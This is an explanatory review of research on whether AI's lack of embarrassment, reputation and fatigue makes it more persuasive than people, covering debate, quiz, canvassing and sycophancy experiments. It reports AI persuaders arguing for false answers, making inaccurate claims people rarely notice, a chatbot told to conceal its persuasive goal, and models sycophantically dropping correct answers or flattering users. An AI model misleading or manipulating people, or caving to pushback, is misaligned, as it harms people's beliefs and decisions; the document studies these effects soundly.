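# Asymmetric social stakes between people and AI, and their effect on persuasion

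## Social stakes and the case that lacking them is an advantage

When two people argue, either can look foolish, get worn out, or damage their reputation. When one side is an AI system, those risks appear to fall on the person alone. Suppose a customer opens a shop's support chat at midnight to ask for a refund on a £60 kettle, which the shop refuses because the kettle is no longer new. The customer has work in the morning, feels a little petty about fighting over a kettle, and would hate to be caught exaggerating how little they have used it. A human agent would also have reasons to cut things short, such as the end of a shift, an unpleasant customer, or the chance of a complaint. A chatbot can keep refusing politely without it getting any harder.

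It is hard to test whether this difference makes AI systems better at arguing, persuading and bargaining, because they differ from people in many other ways.

### What counts as a social stake

Social stakes are what a speaker risks by taking part in a conversation: embarrassment, loss of reputation, and fatigue. Embarrassment happens during the conversation, in front of whoever is there. Loss of reputation comes later and depends on people telling each other what happened. A seller can lie smoothly, feel no embarrassment, and find a month later that customers have stopped coming. Fatigue doesn't depend on what others think of the speaker, but it is a social stake because dealing with people is tiring, especially when they are hostile, and a tired speaker may let a point go that a fresh one would contest.

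Material stakes, such as the £60, a job or a person's physical safety, are separate from social stakes. The two often occur together, since a salesperson with a bad reputation earns less, but one can be high while the other is low. The chatbot has no money of its own, but the shop does. The shop is the chatbot's principal, meaning the person or firm it speaks for.

An AI that wins an argument because it knows consumer law better than the customer wins through skill, not through its lack of social stakes. The claim worth testing is that lacking stakes gives AI a structural advantage, one that remains when both sides' arguments are equally good. But a structural advantage might have nothing to do with stakes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes throughput, the rate at which a persuader produces text, as a structural feature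 of conversations between AI and people. In its experiments, elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems averaged 294 words in under a second. That speed would help an AI even if it could feel embarrassed and cared about its reputation.

### The stakes argument

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, gave an early version of the idea in a list of reasons why AI might out-persuade people. AI systems, they wrote, lack the reputational concerns that humans have, possess "unlimited social stamina" and do not tire. They had in mind police interrogations, and also conversations with people so wearing that a human partner would leave early. Turning their list into an argument takes four premises:

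1. An AI system bears none of the three costs.
2. These costs make human speakers hold back.
3. Holding back makes human speakers less persuasive.
4. The person on the other side of an AI still bears the costs, and does not correct for the difference.

If all four are true, an AI should persuade better than a human who has equally good arguments. Each of them could be false.

Premise 1 is weakest on reputation, because a model, or the firm that sells it, can have a reputation to lose. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who came to see a model as politically slanted rated it less persuasive, were less willing to have an AI challenge their views again, and trusted chatbots in general slightly less. But premise 1 fails outright only if that risk also changes what the model writes. Any such influence has to come from the firm, which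 can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, whereas a human salesperson can feel the risk while speaking.

Premise 2 is false wherever people do not hold back. Someone typing anonymously to a stranger has little face to lose, where face means the favourable image a person tries to keep up in front of others. Fear of embarrassment can also make a speaker prepare harder. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for fatigue and found no sign of it. Their human persuaders often held several conversations back to back and were no less effective in the later ones. These were paid volunteers working within four-hour windows, so the result is weak evidence about a call-centre worker at the end of a bad week. The same result in harsher conditions would refute the part of premise 2 that concerns fatigue.

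Premise 2 also comes with an unstated assumption that the AI does not hold back for some other reason. This is clearly true in some cases. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG in which a language model responded to challenges with more salesmanship, even when its suggestions were wrong. But training can also make a model tend to agree with its user or give way, which researchers call sycophancy. The customer with the kettle would find such a chatbot as easy to beat as an embarrassed human agent.

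Premise 3, that holding back makes a speaker less persuasive, is less obvious. A salesperson who leaves out a doubtful claim, or stops before the customer gets annoyed, may close more sales. Listeners may also give more weight to a speaker who has something to lose by being wrong. However, in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues analysed, the number of fact-checkable claims predicted how much people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. This supports premise 3 if holding back mostly means making fewer claims, but has little bearing on it if holding back mostly means being tactful.

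Premise 4 can fail because people have less at stake socially when they talk to a machine, as with the customer at midnight, whom nobody is watching. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, note that people may be reluctant to admit doubt to another human, and that a private conversation with a language model lowers that social risk. This would make the premise false without helping the person much, since someone who loses no face by giving in may give in more easily. The AI would keep an advantage, but for nearly the opposite reason to the one in the argument.

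Listeners might also correct for the difference by discounting what a speaker with nothing to lose tells them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) offers indirect evidence on this. In its experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI made practically no difference to how far people's views moved. Adding the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive goal, cut the movement from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3. People can therefore correct for a speaker's influence when they learn what the speaker is trying to do.

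Even if lacking social stakes gives an AI an advantage in persuasion, other handicaps could outweigh it. Burtell and Woodside listed several: an AI has no body language, it has never tasted the food it recommends, and many people distrust new technology.

### What persuasion is and how researchers measure it

An argument offers reasons. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of how students resist a robot's wrong answer in mathematics, describes an argument as claims, evidence and links between the two, which the other side can meet with rebuttals and counter-claims. The shop's chatbot is arguing when it quotes the clause about used goods. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter, and argument is only one way to do that. Negotiation aims at terms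 that both sides will accept and does not require anyone to change their mind. The customer can take a £30 voucher and still think the shop is wrong. Manipulation works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their judgement, for instance by inventing a deadline for the voucher. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, contrasts it with persuasion that gives people reasons they can inspect and reject.

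To measure persuasion, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. A control group supplies the comparison. Say 200 people rate the statement "The city should close its centre to cars", and both halves of the group start at an average of 40. One half then talks with a persuader who favours the closure, and its average rises to 52. The other half chats about cooking, and its average drifts to 42, perhaps because the first question set people thinking. The persuader gets credit for the difference between the two changes:

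(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points (pp).

A shift of 10 percentage points may mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a few people moved a long way and the rest didn't move.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed this scheme, with three questions per topic, a control conversation with ChatGPT on a neutral subject, and a statistical adjustment for each person's starting view. Other studies report only the change from before to after the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's shift of 12.6 points for their unlabelled chatbot is one such figure, as their study had no control group that talked about something else. Their comparison between labels is sound because every group talked to the same chatbot, but the 12.6 points are not directly comparable with a figure that subtracts the control group's change.

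Most studies ask participants for their opinion again within minutes of the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues retested participants five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. Study participants have also agreed to sit through the conversation, while voters and shoppers have not. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large shifts in experiments have not turned into visible influence outside them. The stakes argument could therefore be right about what happens within a conversation and still matter little to public opinion.

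### Two ways to test the argument

Direct contests between AI and people cannot show whether lacking social stakes makes AI more persuasive. AI systems now persuade better than even expert humans in text conversations, but their skill and speed could also explain the result. Comparisons of AI-written and human-written messages, which *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* lists among the common designs, have a similar problem because the wording changes along with the author. Two other designs better isolate the effect of stakes.

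One kind of experiment keeps the words fixed and changes who people think wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, so any difference between the groups would have had to come from readers' ideas about the author. Support rose by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Such differences do sometimes appear. Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes work by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to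 opposing messages when they believed that an AI had written them.

In a live conversation the words cannot stay identical, because each reply depends on what the participant has just typed. Researchers fix the model and its instructions instead, and vary only the description of the speaker. The results have gone in every direction:

- Boissin and colleagues had a model argue against 955 people's conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and found no significant difference between "AI" and "expert".
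- Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports on conversations about matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.
- Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected the AI label to help against COVID-19 conspiracy theories, partly because a machine should threaten people's face less. The human label turned out to be nearly twice as effective, and participants found the partner labelled as AI the more face-threatening of the two.

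The topic may explain some of this. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people are warier of an AI when the subject is their health, and most people have little at stake in choosing when to exercise.

Labels only work as a test if they change what people believe about who they are talking to. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 98 to 99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot, including those who saw no label, so the AI notice could hardly change what they believed. A more basic limit is that a language model writes the replies under both labels, so there is no human speaker who could get embarrassed or tired. The design can therefore test premise 4, which is about the listener, but it cannot show whether human speakers hold back or what they lose by doing so.

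The other design keeps the same speaker but removes its speed and volume. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI systems to the pace of their human debaters, aiming for about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. If missing stakes were worth much by themselves, the slowed AI should have kept some of its lead, because it still had no face, no fatigue and no personal reputation at risk. But against elite debaters whom the team had coached for the purpose, the full-speed AI led by 4.1 percentage points and the slowed one by 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

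For short text conversations, that is strong evidence against a large effect of missing stakes. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because the debaters included world champions, and their skill may have offset some benefit that the AI drew from having nothing to lose. The debaters also had little at stake socially, since they were typing to strangers who had not been told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The contest is therefore weak evidence about persuasion on a sales floor or at a public meeting, where a speaker's neighbours may be listening. To test premises 2 and 3 directly, researchers would have to vary the human speakers' stakes, for example by having the same debaters make the same case anonymously to some listeners and under their own names to others.

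## How AI persuaders compare with people, and what explains the gap

In experiments up to about 2025, AI systems and people were roughly equally persuasive. Newer systems are clearly more persuasive than people in text conversations, probably because they can put far more information into each reply. The stakes argument holds only if an AI also gains persuasiveness from having nothing to lose.

### Results up to 2025

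*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports on 600 short debates from the winter of 2023–24. Nine hundred Americans each argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Each side had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent could also see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

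When GPT-4 had those personal facts, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. Without them, the odds were 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −16% to +77%, so there may have been no difference. The paper originally concluded that the personal facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) softened that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, originally 0.04).

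GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents in these debates because the researchers had limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Its lead, where it had one, therefore cannot have come from writing more. This fits poorly with the explanation suggested by later experiments.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer they were pushing. Whether the persuader had to push the right or the wrong answer was random for each question.

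Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' advice 59.9% of the time. The gap was small when the advice was true (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger when it was false (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. False advice cut that to 62% when it came from a human and to 55% when it came from Claude.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave roughly four points by the tenth. Human persuaders were as effective at the end as at the start. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterward, down from 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader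 made almost no difference (60.0% before, 59.1% after).

Over ten questions, listeners penalised the AI for false advice but not the human persuaders. This complicates premise 1 of the stakes argument, which holds that an AI faces no social consequences. The analysis was exploratory, though, and so was the comparison with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that Liu and colleagues tested later without recruiting new human persuaders. DeepSeek's lead over the human persuaders started smaller, at about seven points, and shrank similarly.

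*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. It converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically no difference. However, the results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average describes few of them well.

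The search by Hölbling and colleagues ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now old. The format matters too, because an AI gains nothing from writing quickly if the reader sees one text of moderate length from each side. Seven of the twelve comparisons showed participants a single written message. When the researchers adjusted for model and topic, AI did better relative to people in live conversation than in single messages. They warn that this analysis, with five predictors and twelve data points, may be fitting noise.

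Newer models then moved ahead of ordinary campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how well four models could change people's views on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. In August 2025, conversations with the chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Researchers have to give human persuaders the same chance to talk to find out whether AI is more persuasive than people.

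### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees. In three of the experiments, persuaders typed arguments for one of ten British policy positions. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and six turns, where a turn is one message from the persuadee and one reply. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

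The researchers tested progressively stronger groups of human persuaders. They began with ordinary members of Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They then held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific members competed at persuading strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth. The third group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policy positions by vote. The last group was canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

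| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000; three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, same prizes; eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
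| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Selection and training clearly helped, as the debaters shifted opinions almost twice as far as random laypeople did. But no human group or individual came close to the AI. The best human persuader, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. The AI also led on all ten issues. Among persuadees who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the human group.

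In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. This suggests that the human persuaders did not lose because they tried to compete on facts, where an AI is strongest.

Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions to test whether people could learn from the AI, as players of board games have. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

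After coaching, the debaters' messages were about ten words longer, and they made 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5). The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, with each group compared with the AI conversations in its own experiment.

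The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

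The canvassers were at a disadvantage that the numbers don't reflect. They normally ask in person, and many people find it harder to refuse someone face to face than in text. Typing removes that advantage without handicapping the AI. The experiment does show that the AI's lead extends beyond stated opinions to what people do with small sums of money.

Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies completed the follow-up. By then, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points, reducing its lead over people from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

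So a single conversation has little lasting effect, whether a person or an AI conducts it. This is consistent with Linch's view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026) that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab.

### Slowing the AI down

The researchers tested the slowed AI in the same experiment as the coached debaters. They limited how fast and how much it could write, to match how the debaters had written before coaching.

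For speed, the software held back each reply for a randomly chosen time that averaged 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models that receive an instruction to write about 51 words will often write more or fewer. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, according to how long its messages had been so far:

ℓ = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the planned conversations already collected, and ℓ is the number of words to ask for next. Suppose E is 51 words, and a model has averaged 57 words over the first 40% of the conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 57) / 0.6 = 47 words. If the model averages 47 words from then on, its average over the whole experiment will be 51.

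The limits worked roughly as intended. The slowed AI's messages were close in length to the debaters', and it replied a little faster than the coached debaters did.

| | AI at full speed | Slowed AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Time per reply | under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Turns per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Fact-checkable claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 | about 5 |
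| Lead over coached debaters (pp) | 4.1 | 0.0 | – |

(The figure of about 5 claims for the debaters follows from the coaching results: if 1.6 extra claims were a rise of 54%, the debaters went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5.)

The AI's lead over the coached debaters does not seem to come from keeping people talking longer. Persuadees could leave after the second turn, and their conversations with the full-speed AI ran almost two turns longer than those with the debaters. Conversations with the slowed AI were as long as those with the full-speed AI, and 1.7 turns longer than those with the debaters, but the slowed AI was no more persuasive than the debaters.

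Slowing the AI changed several things at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered. A persuadee who waits a minute and a half for each reply has more time to think of objections and to get bored. The ratings persuadees gave afterwards are weak evidence against boredom as the main cause, because boredom should have lowered enjoyment most. On 100-point scales, the slowed AI lost about 12 points each for the strength of its arguments and how much people had learned, but only six or seven for how understood people felt and how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

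### Is it the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think throughput matters because it lets an AI make more claims. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, and the relationship was as close among the human groups alone. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so padding a message would probably not make it more persuasive.

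This is a correlation between group averages, and such correlations tend to be stronger than those between individuals. It also doesn't explain why claims persuade. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one point a particular person cares about. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case.

Other results fit the explanation less well:

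- Chen and colleagues gave half of their chatbots the same instruction to persuade with information that Hackenburg and colleagues had taken from earlier work. Across all models it made no clear difference, and it made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 markedly less persuasive. An instruction to give information is only a rough way of raising the number of claims, but the result suggests that some models use information badly.
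- With access to personal facts, GPT-4 beat its human debating opponents while writing less than they did. It may have picked better points, as the researchers behind those debates suspect.
- The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and only drew with them. If going from 12 claims to 37 was worth about four points, going from 5 to 12 ought to have been worth something too. The debaters must have made up for it in some other way, or the slowed AI had some weakness that a count of claims misses.

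Liu and colleagues had offered a different explanation for the AI's lead in their quiz. Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and these words were associated with greater success. Message length was no longer clearly linked to success once the analysis included such features of style. This could support the stakes argument, because someone who might look foolish if proved wrong has a reason to avoid "definitely" that an AI lacks.

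The larger experiments did not show this pattern. The AI used fewer words of certainty than the human persuaders, and fewer emphatic words in general. It also hedged less, with fewer expressions like "maybe" or "in my opinion". When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for all of this, the AI's lead was as large as before. In the quiz, too, persuaders who hedged more were no less successful. If fear of embarrassment makes people hedge a lot, this doesn't seem to make them much less persuasive, at least in writing.

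A persuader who wins by making many claims could win even if many of them were false. Persuadees in the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues were very poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether persuadees thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

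The psychologist Tom Stafford, cited in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees the success of fact-based persuasion as good news about how reasonable people are. That seems partly right. It is encouraging that people respond more to information than to stylistic tricks, but they would be better off if they could also tell which information was true.

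Quiz takers did learn to distrust Claude, probably because they often already knew the answer and could recognize the false advice. Few people could recognize a false figure about something like the cost of a housing policy. This matters for the stakes argument because a false claim can damage a speaker's standing only if somebody notices that it is false.

### What is left for social stakes to explain

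Even a person with no social stakes could not write as fast as an AI. The coached debaters wrote about 32 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking.

People may, however, write short messages partly because long ones are rude. Someone who answers a single line with 300 words risks looking like a bore, while an AI runs no such risk. If so, the word limit took away some of the benefit of having no social stakes as well as the benefit of speed, and the draw between the slowed AI and the debaters is weaker evidence that speed alone explains the gap.

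The coaching makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. The debaters had read the AI's long replies, knew they worked, and were competing for £1,000, but their messages grew by only ten words. Slow typing is enough to explain that. The chat software also stopped human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for an answer, so they could hardly have matched the AI's length. A cleaner test would be to let debaters paste prepared paragraphs and see whether they still held back.

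Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how AI and human persuaders would compare if they made equal numbers of claims. This comes closer to measuring a structural advantage, though the arguments could still differ in quality. With the slowed AI excluded, AI was more persuasive by an estimated 0.9 points, with a margin of error from 3.0 points in AI's favour to 1.1 points in people's. With it included, people were more persuasive by an estimated 1.4 points, and the largest AI advantage within the margin of error was 0.1 points. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, so any advantage AI gained from having no face to lose was too small to detect.

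Yet the researchers had very little difference in social stakes to find, because debaters typing to strangers had almost as little to lose socially as the AI did. At worst, a weak argument meant a smaller bonus, a material stake that gave them a reason to try harder.

Social stakes were low in the earlier experiments too. The GPT-4 debates were anonymous. Liu and colleagues point out that changing one's mind about a quiz question has few interpersonal downsides, so their persuadees had little to lose socially. In the GPT-4 debates, participants who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's view, with 37% higher odds of greater agreement. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, but they may also have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

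AI therefore leads by roughly four to eight points when social stakes are low on both sides. If the stakes argument is right, the lead should be larger when the human speaker has more to lose, like a junior employee dealing with an angry client.

AI's lead could also shrink when the human persuader knows the person they are trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that much persuasion by text happens between people who already know each other, and that messages from friends can be unusually effective. A doctor who texts a patient about a vaccine has a reputation to lose, and the patient may listen for that reason.

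## Embarrassment and saving face

So far, when AI systems have been more persuasive than people, those people were typing to strangers and had little reason to feel embarrassed. In a meeting or on a shop floor, people are more careful and leave some arguments unsaid. An AI system presumably feels no such pressure, but many models back down when a user contradicts them, which can also lose an argument.

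### Face and embarrassment

Much of the thinking about embarrassment goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), he describes each person in a conversation as claiming a favourable image, such as that of an honest customer or a competent agent, and as having face for as long as the others accept it. People feel embarrassed when something happens that doesn't fit the image. Suppose the customer with the kettle says they have used it twice, then complains about having to descale it every week. The customer will probably feel embarrassed. The agent may feel awkward too, and may pretend not to have noticed, because people usually protect each other's face as well as their own.

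Scheff (2006), in *Concepts and Concept Formation*, points out that Goffman left most of his new terms undefined, so the line between embarrassment and similar feelings is partly a matter of convention. Embarrassment needs an audience, although *Face Management Theory*, a review of research on the subject, allows for an imagined one. It passes, usually soon after the encounter ends. Shame is a harsher judgement of oneself, which a person can feel alone and for years. Guilt concerns harm done to someone else and pushes people to make amends. Loss of reputation isn't a feeling, and a salesperson can suffer it without finding out.

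The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), used face to explain why people so often avoid saying what they mean. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be liked and approved of, from negative face, the wish to be left free to act. A face-threatening act is anything a speaker does that goes against one of these wishes, in the listener or in the speaker. Demanding a refund presses on the agent's freedom, and admitting to an exaggeration damages the customer's own image. Brown and Levinson described the seriousness of such an act as a sum:

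W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in their culture. The terms have no units, so the formula only ranks acts. Borrowing a pen from a colleague scores low on all three, and asking a new boss for a pay rise scores high. As W rises, speakers become more indirect, and when it is high enough, they say nothing.

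### What fear of embarrassment stops people doing

Staying silent to avoid embarrassment can make a speaker less persuasive. Asking again after a refusal puts more pressure on the listener, but a second refusal makes the speaker look desperate. A negotiator who opens with an extreme demand risks ridicule. Someone who doesn't understand a clause in a contract may nod instead of asking a naive question, and then bargain over terms they have misread. A speaker may also leave out an argument they suspect is weak, although it might have been the one this listener cared about. If persuasion depends largely on the number of claims, as experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, dropping weak arguments makes a speaker less persuasive even when nobody would have rebutted them.

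The social psychologist Bert Brown measured what people will give up to avoid looking bad. In *The effects of need to maintain face on interpersonal bargaining* (1968), participants played a bargaining game against an opponent who secretly worked for the researcher and systematically exploited them. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had fared just as badly, that they had looked good. When given a chance to retaliate, the participants who had been mocked were more likely to do so, and did so more severely, even though it reduced their own winnings.

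In another of Brown's experiments, participants could describe their feelings and demonstrate an embarrassing task in front of a panel, or accept a smaller payment to write an anonymous description instead. They gave up more money to avoid appearing before the panel when its purpose was to evaluate them.

The panel experiment fits premise 2 of the stakes argument well, because people paid to avoid speaking, but the bargaining experiment fits it less well. Embarrassment made those participants more aggressive, and they hurt themselves by spending money on revenge. An AI in their place might have earned more, but by staying calm rather than by being bolder. A strong need to save face also makes people much less likely to comply with threats, which helps them when the other side is trying to bully them. So it isn't obvious that having face to lose makes someone a worse bargainer overall.

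### AI systems that give way

Some models show little of the tact that Brown and Levinson described. People usually soften a refusal with an apology, an excuse or a hedge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that language models refused explicitly 90% of the time, used no hedges, and gave an explanation before refusing in only 3% of cases. But according to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), when a user's question contains a factual mistake, models often mix their correction with hedging and agreement, and the user may still believe the mistake afterward.

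Many models change their answer when the user pushes back. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematical and medical questions, and recorded what they called sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases. Most of these changes were to a correct answer (44% of all cases), and the rest were to a wrong one (about 15%).

Later studies have varied the kind of pushback. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34%. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) removed the social pressure and showed seven models a written argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. The share of cases in which a model abandoned the right answer ranged from 17.5% for a mid-sized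 Qwen model to 97.3% for a small Llama model, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%.

Being contradicted also affects a model's answers, separately from the content of the contradiction. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models with sentences such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong. When the sentence came before the question, models trained as assistants followed it on 12 to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. When it came as a reply to the answer the model had just given, they followed it on 61 to 100%.

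Yao and colleagues trace this to the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. When an objection came without reasons ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their answers, and every assistant version dropped them more often. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, got a different result with stronger objections that escalated to justifications and citations. Their base models abandoned correct answers in 59 to 78% of cases, and the finished models in 43 to 68%. The two results are compatible if base models tend to treat whatever the text asserts as true, while assistants have also learned to back down when someone objects.

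Yang and colleagues also measured how far models protect the user's face when giving advice. The test, called ELEPHANT, counts how often a model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. Base models scored 41 to 53% and finished models 74 to 87%, so models learn to protect the user's face during training, even though they may have none of their own. Most of the increase came from training on example conversations, before the stage at which models learn from people's preferences between answers.

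### Giving way or changing one's mind

A model that changes its answer after an objection may simply have checked its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions, objected to every answer without giving a reason, and counted changes in both directions. The effect on accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. One model, Qwen3-4B, started with 66% right. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) in reply, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3%, and accuracy didn't improve. Much of what looks like spinelessness in short tests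 may therefore be a lack of room to reason. Very small models are an exception, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that pushback destroys more of their correct answers than it repairs.

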